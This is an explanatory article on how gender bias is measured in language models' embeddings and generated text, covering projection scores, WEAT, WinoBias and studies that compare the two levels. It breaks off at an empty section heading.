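# Gender bias in the embeddings and in the generated text of open-source language models

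## Where gender bias can be measured in a language model

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to attach a gender to people, jobs or activities when the text gives no reason to. For example, a model has this bias if it continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about an electrician with "he" when neither sentence mentions a gender. Researchers look for output-level bias in the model's text, predictions or decisions, and for embedding-level bias in the vectors, the long lists of numbers that represent words while the model computes. Many papers call the first "extrinsic" bias and the second "intrinsic" bias.

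Measuring bias in both the embeddings and the generated text is useful because a developer can train a model until its text looks neutral, but the text alone does not show whether the embeddings still associate nurses with women. If they do, a differently worded request might bring that association back into the text.

### One sentence, from tokens to text

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the prompt "My friend is a nurse" in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a stored vector, called an input embedding, for each one. At this stage "nurse" has the same vector it would have in any other sentence.

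The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, an operation called attention. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. "She" might get a high probability here and "he" a low one. A program generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the sentence and running the model again.

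A language model samples each continuation at random, so a single one is weak evidence. Bouchouchi and colleagues sampled sixty continuations per occupation, ten for each of six openings such as "My friend", "Someone I know" and "This person". When the occupation was nurse, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they mainly report on, wrote almost exclusively about women.

Older systems such as word2vec and fastText have only the lookup table. They produce static embeddings, one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". A hidden state differs between the two phrases because it draws on the surrounding words. Static embeddings can't generate text, so measuring their output-level bias requires training another system on top of them and testing that system. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*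 (Katô and Miyao, 2024) does this with programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to and programs that detect hate speech.

Models that compute hidden states come in two main designs. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. Google trained it to fill in blanks, and each token's vector draws on the words on both sides of it. Llama, Mistral and Gemma are decoders, which draw only on earlier words and learn to predict the next one. This matters for measuring bias because in "My friend is a nurse", a decoder computes the hidden state of "friend" before it reaches "nurse", so that vector would be identical if the friend were an electrician. Only the final token's vector draws on the whole sentence, and Bouchouchi and colleagues use that one.

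*A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models* (Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors of gender words and job words in Llama 2. In this model, a word's vector can reflect the words before it but not the words after it. The paper therefore uses each statement twice, the second time in reverse order, as in "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." In the second sentence, each word's vector can reflect an earlier mention of the other word.

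Three studies of embedding-level bias also used different layers, so they did not measure the same quantity. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues used the last layer, while Bouchouchi and colleagues computed a separate score at every layer. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, averaged over all layers of twelve open models, including the input embeddings. They also averaged over example sentences and over the pieces of any word that the tokenizer had split.

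These measurements require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that sells access to a chatbot normally returns only the text, not the hidden states. With open weights, researchers can run the model on their own machines and record every vector it computes. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) needed more than the final weights to find out when in training a bias changed. Their paper, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, uses OLMo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage.

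### Projection onto a gender direction

Both standard embedding measures were first developed on static embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News text. This gave a direction along which every other word has a position. Among occupations, homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro and skipper furthest towards "he". The occupations' positions had a moderate rank correlation (0.51, where 1 would mean an identical order) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. They correlated much more strongly (0.81) with the positions in a second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm.

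A single pair of words gives an unreliable measure of gender because "man", for example, can also mean people in general or be a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences between the embeddings in ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son". They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation, and they named it the gender direction.

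The same idea carries over to hidden states. Bouchouchi and colleagues estimate a gender direction at each layer from the average difference between paired words, and then compute a score for each occupation:

$$s^{l}(e)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} h^{l}(x_{p,e})\cdot v^{l}$$

Here $e$ is the occupation, $P$ is the set of openings, $x_{p,e}$ is the prompt that joins an opening to the occupation, $h^{l}$ is the final token's hidden state at layer $l$, and $v^{l}$ is the gender direction at that layer, scaled to length one. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Positive scores lie on the female side.

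Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. The gender direction is (1, 0), and the hidden states are (3, 4) for "My friend is a nurse" and (2, 5) for "This person is a nurse". Their projections onto the gender direction are 3 and 2, so the score for "nurse" is the average, 2.5. If the same openings with "electrician" give (−1, 5) and (−2, 4), the score for "electrician" is −1.5. The second entry of each vector, which might hold other information about the sentence, does not affect the score.

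Raw scores are hard to compare across layers, because doubling the length of every hidden state would double every score without changing the bias, and hidden states tend to get longer in later layers. Bouchouchi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the spread of the scores across occupations by the average length of the hidden states, then check whether the result exceeds what 200 random directions produce. Zero is also not a reliable neutral point. In the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even the word "male" fell on the female side of zero, though less far than "female" did. It is therefore safer to interpret the difference between the scores for "nurse" and "electrician" than the sign of either score.

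More fundamentally, gender may not lie along a single line. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of BERT, relays a 2020 argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, and that early methods picked a few of them by intuition. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) write that debiasing methods based on principal component analysis assume a few components hold most of the bias, and that it has remained unclear what these methods remove. A vector with a low projection score may therefore still hold plenty of gender information in other directions. A high score is stronger evidence, and researchers can test whether the part of the vector along the measured direction affects the model's behavior by using directional ablation, which deletes that part while the model runs.

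### The Word Embedding Association Test

The other measure, WEAT, is based on a psychological test called the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction time with the closeness of word vectors. WEAT measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

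WEAT needs four sets of words. For bias about jobs, $J_M$ holds stereotypically male jobs, $J_F$ stereotypically female jobs, $M$ male words and $F$ female words. Each job $j$ gets a score $g(j)$ for how much closer it lies, on average, to the male words:

$$g(j)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\cos(j,m)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\cos(j,f)$$

The test statistic adds up the scores of the male jobs and subtracts those of the female jobs:

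$$\mathrm{WEAT}=\sum_{j\in J_M}g(j)-\sum_{j\in J_F}g(j)$$

Most papers report an effect size, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the jobs together:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{j\in J_M}\,g(j)-\mathrm{mean}_{j\in J_F}\,g(j)}{\mathrm{std}_{j\in J_M\cup J_F}\,g(j)}$$

For example, let "he" be (−0.8, 0.6) and "she" be (0.8, 0.6). The male jobs are electrician at (−0.6, 0.8) and cook at (0, 1), and the female jobs are nurse at (0.6, 0.8) and teacher, also at (0, 1). All these vectors have length one, so the cosine is the dot product. Nurse has a cosine of 0 with "he" and 0.96 with "she", so its score is 0 − 0.96 = −0.96. Electrician scores 0.96, and cook and teacher score 0. WEAT is 0.96 − (−0.96) = 1.92. The average score is 0.48 for the male jobs and −0.48 for the female jobs, and the standard deviation of the four scores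 is about 0.68. The effect size $d$ is therefore about 1.41, out of a maximum of 2.

If the scores of nurse and electrician shrink to a tenth of their size, WEAT falls to 0.19, but $d$ is still 1.41 because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of jobs separate, not how far apart they lie, which matters when models are ranked by it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also warned against comparing their effect sizes with those from psychological experiments. Their flowers and insects gave an effect size of 1.50, close to the original experiment's 1.35, but the experiment's figure reflects variation between people and theirs reflects variation between words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

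When all vectors have length one, a word's WEAT score equals its dot product with the average male vector minus the average female vector. This is the same as projecting the word onto a gender direction, up to a change of sign and scale. The WEAT score and the projection can differ when the direction comes from different word pairs or from principal components, or when vectors differ in length, as hidden states do.

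### Gender in predictions and text

BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so gender bias can be measured in the words it predicts. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) uses a sentence with a blank before "is a doctor", and BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615. That figure alone is weak evidence that BERT associates doctors with men, because "He" is commonly the likelier word whatever the job. One of the scores the paper surveys corrects for that baseline. Although a prediction is a kind of output, researchers often class probability tests as intrinsic, as Bouchouchi and colleagues note. One paper that reports "intrinsic bias" may therefore have measured vectors, and another predictions.

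With a decoder it is simpler to let the model write and count the women and men. Bouchouchi and colleagues had a larger model label each continuation as female, male or neutral, and scored each occupation as

$$\mathrm{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

where the three counts are the numbers of female, male and neutral continuations. If 45 of the sixty continuations about nurses are female, 3 male and 12 neutral, the score is 42/60, or 0.70. A model that never reveals a gender scores 0, and so does one that writes about women and men equally often. The authors chose this on purpose, since they wanted to measure preference for one gender and not skill at neutral writing. They then combine the scores of all occupations into a single polarization score between 0 and 1.

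The best-known structured test is WinoBias, which *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced for programs that match pronouns to people. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, which it classifies as male or female using US labour statistics. One sentence, in the wording Katô and Miyao quote, is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she", but with "she" the right answer goes against the stereotype. The bias score is accuracy on the stereotyped sentences minus accuracy on the anti-stereotyped ones, and a system passes if it does equally well on both.

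Half of the test's sentences require knowledge of the world. In the other half, grammar helps too: "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." The best neural system of the time was scored on held-out sentences using F1, which combines precision and recall. On the knowledge half, it scored 74.9 when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype for the occupation and 47.7 when it contradicted it. On the grammar half, the scores were 88.6 and 77.3. The average gap across the three systems that Zhao and colleagues tried was 21.1 points. They cautioned that although failing the test shows that a system is biased, a biased system can still pass.

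WinoBias is still used to test large language models, including in *The Confidence Trap* (2026). *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) turns it into a fill-in task and compares the probabilities of the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped choice. It also tracks the probability of any other word. On one Llama model, a debiasing method brought the gap between the two choices almost to zero, but it also damaged the model's command of language, moving much of the probability to words that were neither option.

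Few people ask a chatbot to resolve pronouns, and longer texts are closer to ordinary use. Bouchouchi and colleagues also gave models requests such as "Write a bedtime story about a nurse". Gadhia and colleagues asked for narratives of up to 300 words about workers in 15 occupations. Of the narratives for which they specified a gender, 15.9% were in the first person and contained no gendered pronoun, so counting pronouns would have missed these. They used a classifier that considers names, titles and pronouns together, and it recovered the specified gender 90.5% of the time. Bouchouchi and colleagues instructed their labelling model to ignore names, so a story about a nurse called Maria with no other clue to gender would be labelled neutral in their study and probably female in Gadhia and colleagues' study.

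The studies also differ in the baseline they use to measure bias. Gadhia and colleagues compare the share of women in their narratives with the share in the US workforce, as a reference point, not a target. In the labour figures behind WinoBias, 90% of nurses are women. A model that portrayed 90% of nurses as women would match those figures but still get a bias score of 0.8 from the formula above.

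A model's design also limits how its bias can be measured. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) measured bias in the embeddings and output of BERT and two versions of Llama 2. Because BERT cannot write a story, the study tested it by masked-word prediction and the Llama models by narrative completion. Any difference it found between BERT and Llama is therefore partly due to the different tests.

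### Instruction tuning and debiasing fine-tuning

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, since many web pages continue that way. Instruction tuning makes it follow requests. According to Gadhia and colleagues, OLMo 3 is tuned in three stages. It is trained first on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers usually include some safety training, but gender bias is at most a small part of what they are trying to change.

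Debiasing fine-tuning trains a model specifically to reduce its bias. One method adds copies of the training text with the genders swapped. This method produced the altered BERT that Nizhnichenkov and colleagues examined. Bouchouchi and colleagues collected more than 12,000 examples from bias datasets and trained their models on them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Some of the examples came from WinoBias, so a good WinoBias score from one of these models would be weak evidence that it is less biased.

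Papers use "alignment" and "bias mitigation" for both instruction tuning and later fine-tuning, so the two are easy to confuse. Bouchouchi and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and gemma-7b-it, which were already instruction-tuned. "Before fine-tuning" in their results therefore means after instruction tuning, and their comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues, in the Llama half of their study, compared the base model Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat and treated the chat version as the one with less bias. This comparison does test instruction tuning, so results from the two studies can differ without contradicting each other.

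### Two questions and four views

The first question is whether more bias in the vectors goes with more bias in the text. An early result from Zhao and colleagues suggested that it might. When they gave their neural system debiased word embeddings, its gap on the knowledge half of WinoBias fell from 21.3 points to 7.9. The second question is what tuning changes, in particular whether the vectors change when the text becomes less stereotyped.

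One view is that bias in embeddings does not predict bias in output, because WEAT scores mostly failed to correlate with bias in finished systems in experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in 2021. Katô and Miyao suspected that those experiments had compared different biases. Their suspicion led to the view that bias in embeddings and bias in output do agree, at least in some settings, when both measures test the same bias. Another view is that tuning hides bias without removing it. Similarly, according to *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that debiased embeddings kept some of their biased information. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues hold instead that tuning changes the embeddings too, since the gaps between male and female words mostly narrowed in both BERT and Llama 2.

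## The view that bias in embeddings does not predict bias in output

On this view, a bias score computed from a model's embeddings is a poor predictor of bias in the model's decisions or text. Supporters accept that embeddings contain gender stereotypes, but they object to treating a lower WEAT score as progress, because a system affects people only through its output.

The central evidence comes from *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, which Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2020 and published at a conference the next year. A recent survey had found that a third of research papers on bias in language technology were about word embeddings, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study confirming that debiasing embeddings makes applications fairer. Zhao and colleagues had found that debiased embeddings narrowed the gap on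 WinoBias, but one before-and-after comparison cannot show whether bias in embeddings and bias in applications generally rise and fall together.

### Altering the vectors and testing the application

To test whether WEAT scores correlate with bias in applications, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors and made altered versions, some less biased than the original and some more. For each version, they computed WEAT scores, trained an application on the vectors, and measured the application's bias. They then compared the two measures across hundreds of trained models.

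The researchers altered the embeddings in two ways. The first, dataset balancing, changes the text the embeddings are trained on. To reduce bias, they removed some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To increase it, they removed some sentences that go against the stereotype, such as "She was a talented analyst". They always kept at least 95% of the text. The second method, Attract-Repel, changes the vectors after training. It was designed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. To reduce bias, the researchers used it to push "she" away from "housekeeper" and pull it towards "analyst", and they did the opposite to increase bias.

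The better-known way to debias an embedding is to delete the gender direction. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided this method because it leaves each word with the same nearest neighbours, so it might lower the WEAT score without changing much that an application uses. They chose methods that move many words relative to one another, which made changes in the vectors more likely to affect the output.

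The applications were a coreference system, tested on WinoBias, and programs that detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For the English hate-speech test, the researchers labelled ten thousand tweets by hand as aimed at men, women or neither. They froze the vectors so that training the application could not change them. They measured application bias as the gap between groups in precision and in recall. In hate-speech detection, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that are flagged. To measure gender bias in the English embeddings, they used three WEAT tests, which compare male and female words with words for career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art.

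| Application and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with dataset balancing | The same pattern, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, with dataset balancing only |

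A dependable predictor would show a clear positive correlation in every cell of this table, but WEAT comes close only for word2vec on coreference. The researchers most expected a correlation there, because WinoBias and the WEAT tests both use words about careers. They suggest that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. The vector for "childish" depends on "child", "ish" and many shorter strings, so changing one word's vector also changes the vectors of other words that share its fragments.

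The English hate-speech results are more damaging to WEAT than a plain absence of correlation. The recall gap moved in the same direction as the WEAT score with Attract-Repel, but in the opposite direction with dataset balancing. A developer who saw only that the WEAT score had fallen could not tell which way the recall gap would move. The choice of embedding affected the classifier even before any alteration. With fastText, the classifier's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for that aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

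The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they rest on fewer data points and on one WEAT test for each type of bias. The authors thought the positive correlation for migrants was probably noise. The Spanish classifier also recognised hate speech against women more easily than other hate speech, so it had no bias against women.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that a developer can either search for a combination of word lists, embedding and debiasing method that happens to predict bias in a particular application, or build the application and test it directly. They thought direct testing might be no more work. They still considered WEAT useful for studying bias in human writing. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) also describes embedding tests as insufficient for understanding how bias will show up in output.

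The researchers also pointed out that all their applications were classifiers, and that text generation might behave differently. They cited a study by Vig and colleagues in which the embedding layer affected gender bias in generated text more than any other layer did. They still expected the relationship to be even less clear in larger models, because these models also split words into pieces. That extrapolation is much less secure than their result for classifiers, because a chatbot has no separately trained application between its hidden states and its text.

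### Why the two levels could come apart

Training for a task can override the gender information in the vectors. A coreference system learns from its own training text how much weight to give each part of a vector. It can learn to ignore the gender information in "nurse", or it can pick up a new stereotype from the examples. Delobelle and colleagues make the same point about BERT, which developers usually fine-tune on labelled examples that can add bias. Fine-tuning normally changes BERT's weights too, so a bias score from before fine-tuning describes vectors the finished system no longer produces.

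This explanation is weaker for a chatbot that people simply prompt. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and lists weak or negligible correlations in studies of fine-tuned models, but stronger ones in studies that prompted models or had them write summaries.

Context can also outweigh any single word. WEAT compares words in isolation, whereas a model that screens job applicants also reads about their education and experience. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames and social class. Given only a surname, eight current models divided 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. Seven gave significantly more points to the high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. The models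 then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, using records that were identical except for the name. For five models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20 (p = 0.63), but eight models are too few for a precise estimate. The experiment shows that a model can produce a stereotype on request and barely use it in a decision. It does not test embeddings, because X measured the associations by prompting.

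A third reason is that the scores depend on the words researchers choose. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined an existing Spanish translation of WEAT and found that nearly all its nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to lie close together in an embedding, so the translated test partly measured grammar. They replaced many of the nouns with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

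The choice of sentences affects the measured correlation, as does the choice of words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examines an earlier finding that the amount of gender information in a model's hidden states correlated strongly with bias in its output. The earlier researchers took both measurements on the same dataset. When the embedding-level measurement came from a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). Katô and Miyao raise a related objection, that the 2021 experiments compared different biases.

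### First names and occupations in newer models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) examined the question in four open language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They estimated a gender direction from nine word pairs, averaging each word's hidden states over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, and projected 470 first names onto it.

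The direction was checked with a simple classifier trained to predict whether a name is more common among women or men. For Llama, the classifier was right about 75% of the time, whether it used the whole vector or only the projection onto the direction. For Mistral, accuracy fell from 74% with the whole vector to 68% with only the projection.

An and colleagues then took 7,560 biographies without names or pronouns, from 28 occupations, and inserted every name into each one. The models had to identify each person's occupation, with about 3.55 million prompts per model. One biography described a writer of religious books for sports fans. Llama labelled the writer a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, and a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

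For each occupation, the researchers computed two correlations across the 470 names:

- The bias coefficient relates the percentage of women among people with a name to how often the model identifies the occupation correctly. It is positive if the model does better with female names.
- The internal coefficient relates the name's projection onto the gender direction to the average probability that the model gives the correct occupation.

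If the projection explained the biased predictions, occupations with a high bias coefficient would also have a high internal coefficient. For Llama, this held for some occupations and failed badly for others:

| Occupation | Women in the biographies | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Teacher | 60% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
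| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 37% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Surgeon | 15% | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

The internal coefficients reflected little of the bias in the generated text for nurses, and indicated a large bias for professors when the text had almost none. For surgeons, the internal coefficient had the opposite sign from the bias in the text.

Across all 28 occupations, however, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. An and colleagues describe the correlation as limited. That seems fair for individual occupations but too pessimistic for the overall ranking. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which also studies how bias carries over from one setting to another, counts a correlation of 0.40 as moderate and 0.70 as strong. By that standard, the correlation is strong in three of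 the four models.

The internal coefficient even reflected a difference between models that employment figures would not suggest. Only 14% of the DJ biographies were about women. Llama identified DJs more accurately with male names (−0.38), but Mistral was more accurate with female names (0.31). The internal coefficients had the same signs, −0.59 for Llama and 0.22 for Mistral.

Still, these correlations overstate how well vectors alone could predict bias. Both coefficients include the model's success at identifying occupations, which partly explains why they agree. A developer would also have to run the model on the biographies to calculate the internal coefficient, and it would then be simpler to measure the biased predictions directly.

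Another result suggests that part of the problem is reducing gender to a single direction. When An and colleagues asked the models directly whether a name was male or female, the probability of "female" correlated with the actual share of people with that name who are women at 0.87 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral. The projections correlated with it less strongly, at 0.65 and 0.40. The models therefore had more information about the gender of names than the projection captured. All four models are small, and the task was again classification, so this experiment also does not show what happens in longer generated text.

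### Tests that disagree with one another

A test can hardly predict bias in output if small changes to the test alter its result. To test hidden states, researchers often place words in sentences with as little meaning as possible, such as "This is the nurse." Delobelle and colleagues checked whether the choice of sentence affects BERT's bias score. They drew 20 random samples of occupations and scored each one in eleven sentence templates, using a version of WEAT for sentences. If the templates were interchangeable, the samples that looked most biased with one would also look most biased with the others.

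The near-meaningless templates often did not correlate well with one another. Delobelle and colleagues first used the vector of a marker at the start of the input, which people commonly treat as a summary of the whole sentence. With this vector, some templates correlated weakly and some negatively. In the first version of the paper, even "There is the …" and "The … is there", which use the same words, had a slightly negative correlation. The results were more consistent with the vector of the inserted word itself.

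They then compared complete tests on five encoder models. One was the score that corrects for how common "he" is regardless of the job. This is a likelihood test, meaning it is based on word probabilities, and it correlated negatively with all three variants of WEAT (−0.14 to −0.49). CrowS-Pairs, another likelihood test, compares stereotyped sentences with altered versions, and it agreed better with the WEAT variants.

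Delobelle and colleagues found "no tangible evidence of intrinsic bias relating to extrinsic bias" and recommended avoiding measures that use embeddings. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) likewise found no dependable correlation across 19 models. However, Delobelle and colleagues also found that a WEAT variant that uses the word's own vector correlated strongly with bias in identifying occupations from biographies, and they recommend including it in a mix of tests. They tested only five models, so neither this correlation nor the lack of correlation for other measures is very secure.

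Different likelihood tests can also rank the same models differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the gender portions of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, another collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and debiased versions of them, 19 models in all. With the original sentences, the two tests' scores had a rank correlation of 0.325, which was not statistically significant. The correlation rose to 0.447 after they corrected or removed faulty sentences.

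On the corrected sentences, a debiased version of BERT preferred the stereotype in 49.5% of CrowS-Pairs items, close to the neutral 50%, but in 61.5% of StereoSet items. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore warn that a low bias score on one benchmark does not prove that a model is fair.

They traced much of the disagreement to content. Over half of the CrowS-Pairs sentences were about roles and behaviour, compared with 22% in StereoSet, which had more sentences about attitudes and beliefs. When they gave each kind of stereotype equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.667. Tests of finished systems also disagree with each other. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applies ten output-level tests to ten frontier models and finds that the tests rank the models differently.

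Disagreement within each level limits how strong a correlation between the levels can be. If the errors in the tests are random and independent, a standard formula in statistics gives the correlation that researchers should expect to observe:

$$r_{\mathrm{observed}}=r_{\mathrm{true}}\sqrt{c_E\,c_O}$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the correlation between the actual biases at the two levels, $c_E$ is the correlation between two equally good tests of embedding-level bias, and $c_O$ is the same for output-level bias. Suppose $c_E$ is 0.5 and $c_O$ is 0.6. Even if the two biases were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55. A weak observed correlation is still a good reason not to rely on the embedding test when deciding whether a system is safe to release, but it is much weaker evidence that the biases themselves are unrelated.

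## The view that the two levels agree when they measure the same bias

Two tests can disagree because of random error, but also because they measure different things. In the experiments of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, the WEAT tests covered careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias tested whether a system associates doctors with men and secretaries with women. Knowing that "algebra" lies closer to "he" than to "she" reveals little about "secretary". Katô and Miyao therefore asked whether the lack of correlation was real or came from this mismatch.

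On this view, bias in a model's embeddings correlates with bias in its generated text when both measures test the same stereotype, ideally with the same words or in the same sentences. This view does not support using a standard WEAT score as a general measure of a model's bias, so its supporters can accept much of what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommended.

### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao repeated the English half of the earlier experiments with the same two embedding algorithms, the same coreference system and hate-speech classifier designs, and the same two methods of raising or lowering bias. They mainly changed the words used to compute the WEAT score. For WinoBias, they used the test's own male and female occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". They also computed the earlier study's three WEAT tests for comparison.

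A correlation is informative only if the embeddings differ in how biased they are. To get a wide range of bias, the researchers ran dataset balancing at ten strengths in each direction. At the strongest debiasing setting, they removed every stereotyped sentence from the training text, and at the weakest they kept about 90% of them. They also ran Attract-Repel with a range of settings. This gave them 45 embeddings per condition. The table shows the rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the application's F1 gap.

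| Test of the application | Embedding | WEAT with matched words | The three standard WEAT tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, knowledge half | word2vec | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| WinoBias, knowledge half | fastText | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| WinoBias, grammar half | word2vec | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 |
| WinoBias, grammar half | fastText | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
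| Hate speech, gender | fastText | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

WEAT scores from matched words ranked the embeddings in nearly the same order as WinoBias scores did. The standard words gave WEAT scores that were almost unrelated to WinoBias scores, even for word2vec, for which the earlier study had found a moderate correlation.

Matching also helped a second embedding measure, RNSB, which trains a small classifier to tell "he" and "him" from "she" and "her", then applies it to the occupations. With matched words, RNSB's correlations with WinoBias were between 0.56 and 0.67, compared with at most 0.11 with the standard lists. Katô and Miyao still considered RNSB too unreliable to estimate a WinoBias score, because embeddings with similar RNSB values had very different WinoBias results.

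They attribute the contrast between coreference and hate speech to WinoBias being unusually close to WEAT. A coreference system has to match a pronoun to one of two occupations, and WEAT compares the distances between the same occupations and pronouns. A hate-speech classifier has to classify a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

The matching was probably also worse for hate speech. No ready-made word lists existed, so the researchers chose words by hand from those that were unusually common in hateful or harmless tweets. Their eight "unhateful" words were "thanks", "win", "long", "liked", "top", "star", "national" and a dash, which has no clear link to any stereotype.

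The F1 score may hide part of the relationship too. If an embedding places male words close to hateful ones, a classifier should flag more tweets aimed at men. It would catch more of the real hate speech against men, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless tweets, which lowers precision. F1 combines the two, so these effects partly cancel. As expected, the correlation was positive for recall (0.33 for word2vec and 0.21 for fastText) and negative for precision (−0.11 and −0.14). Only the 0.33 was statistically significant, so any link is weak.

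Even for coreference, a good WEAT score does not guarantee an unbiased system. Katô and Miyao warn that when the matched WEAT score was zero, the F1 gap on WinoBias was still around 0.1, or 10 points on the scale that Zhao and colleagues used. Two scores can rise and fall together without reaching zero together. The remaining gap may come from the coreference system's training text, which can introduce stereotypes of its own.

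The experiment's design also produces part of the correlation. The two WEAT columns in the table come from different sets of embeddings. For the matched column, the researchers altered the embeddings using an expanded version of the WinoBias word lists. Attract-Repel therefore moved "she" and the female occupations closer together or further apart, which changes the matched WEAT score almost by definition. The coreference system then learned from those same vectors. For the standard column, the researchers altered the embeddings using words such as "algebra" and "poetry", so there was little reason to expect the WinoBias scores to change.

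The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing an association in an embedding changes the same association in a system trained on it, which is what someone planning to debias an embedding for a coreference system needs to know. It is weaker evidence that a matched WEAT score could rank unaltered embeddings. The 2022 comparison of 19 language models also took its words from the output tests, and it found no dependable correlation. Katô and Miyao object that none of those models had been debiased, and that a correlation study needs many data points with varied levels of bias. The objection is fair, but a developer choosing between existing models faces the same narrow range of bias levels.

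### Matching the prompts

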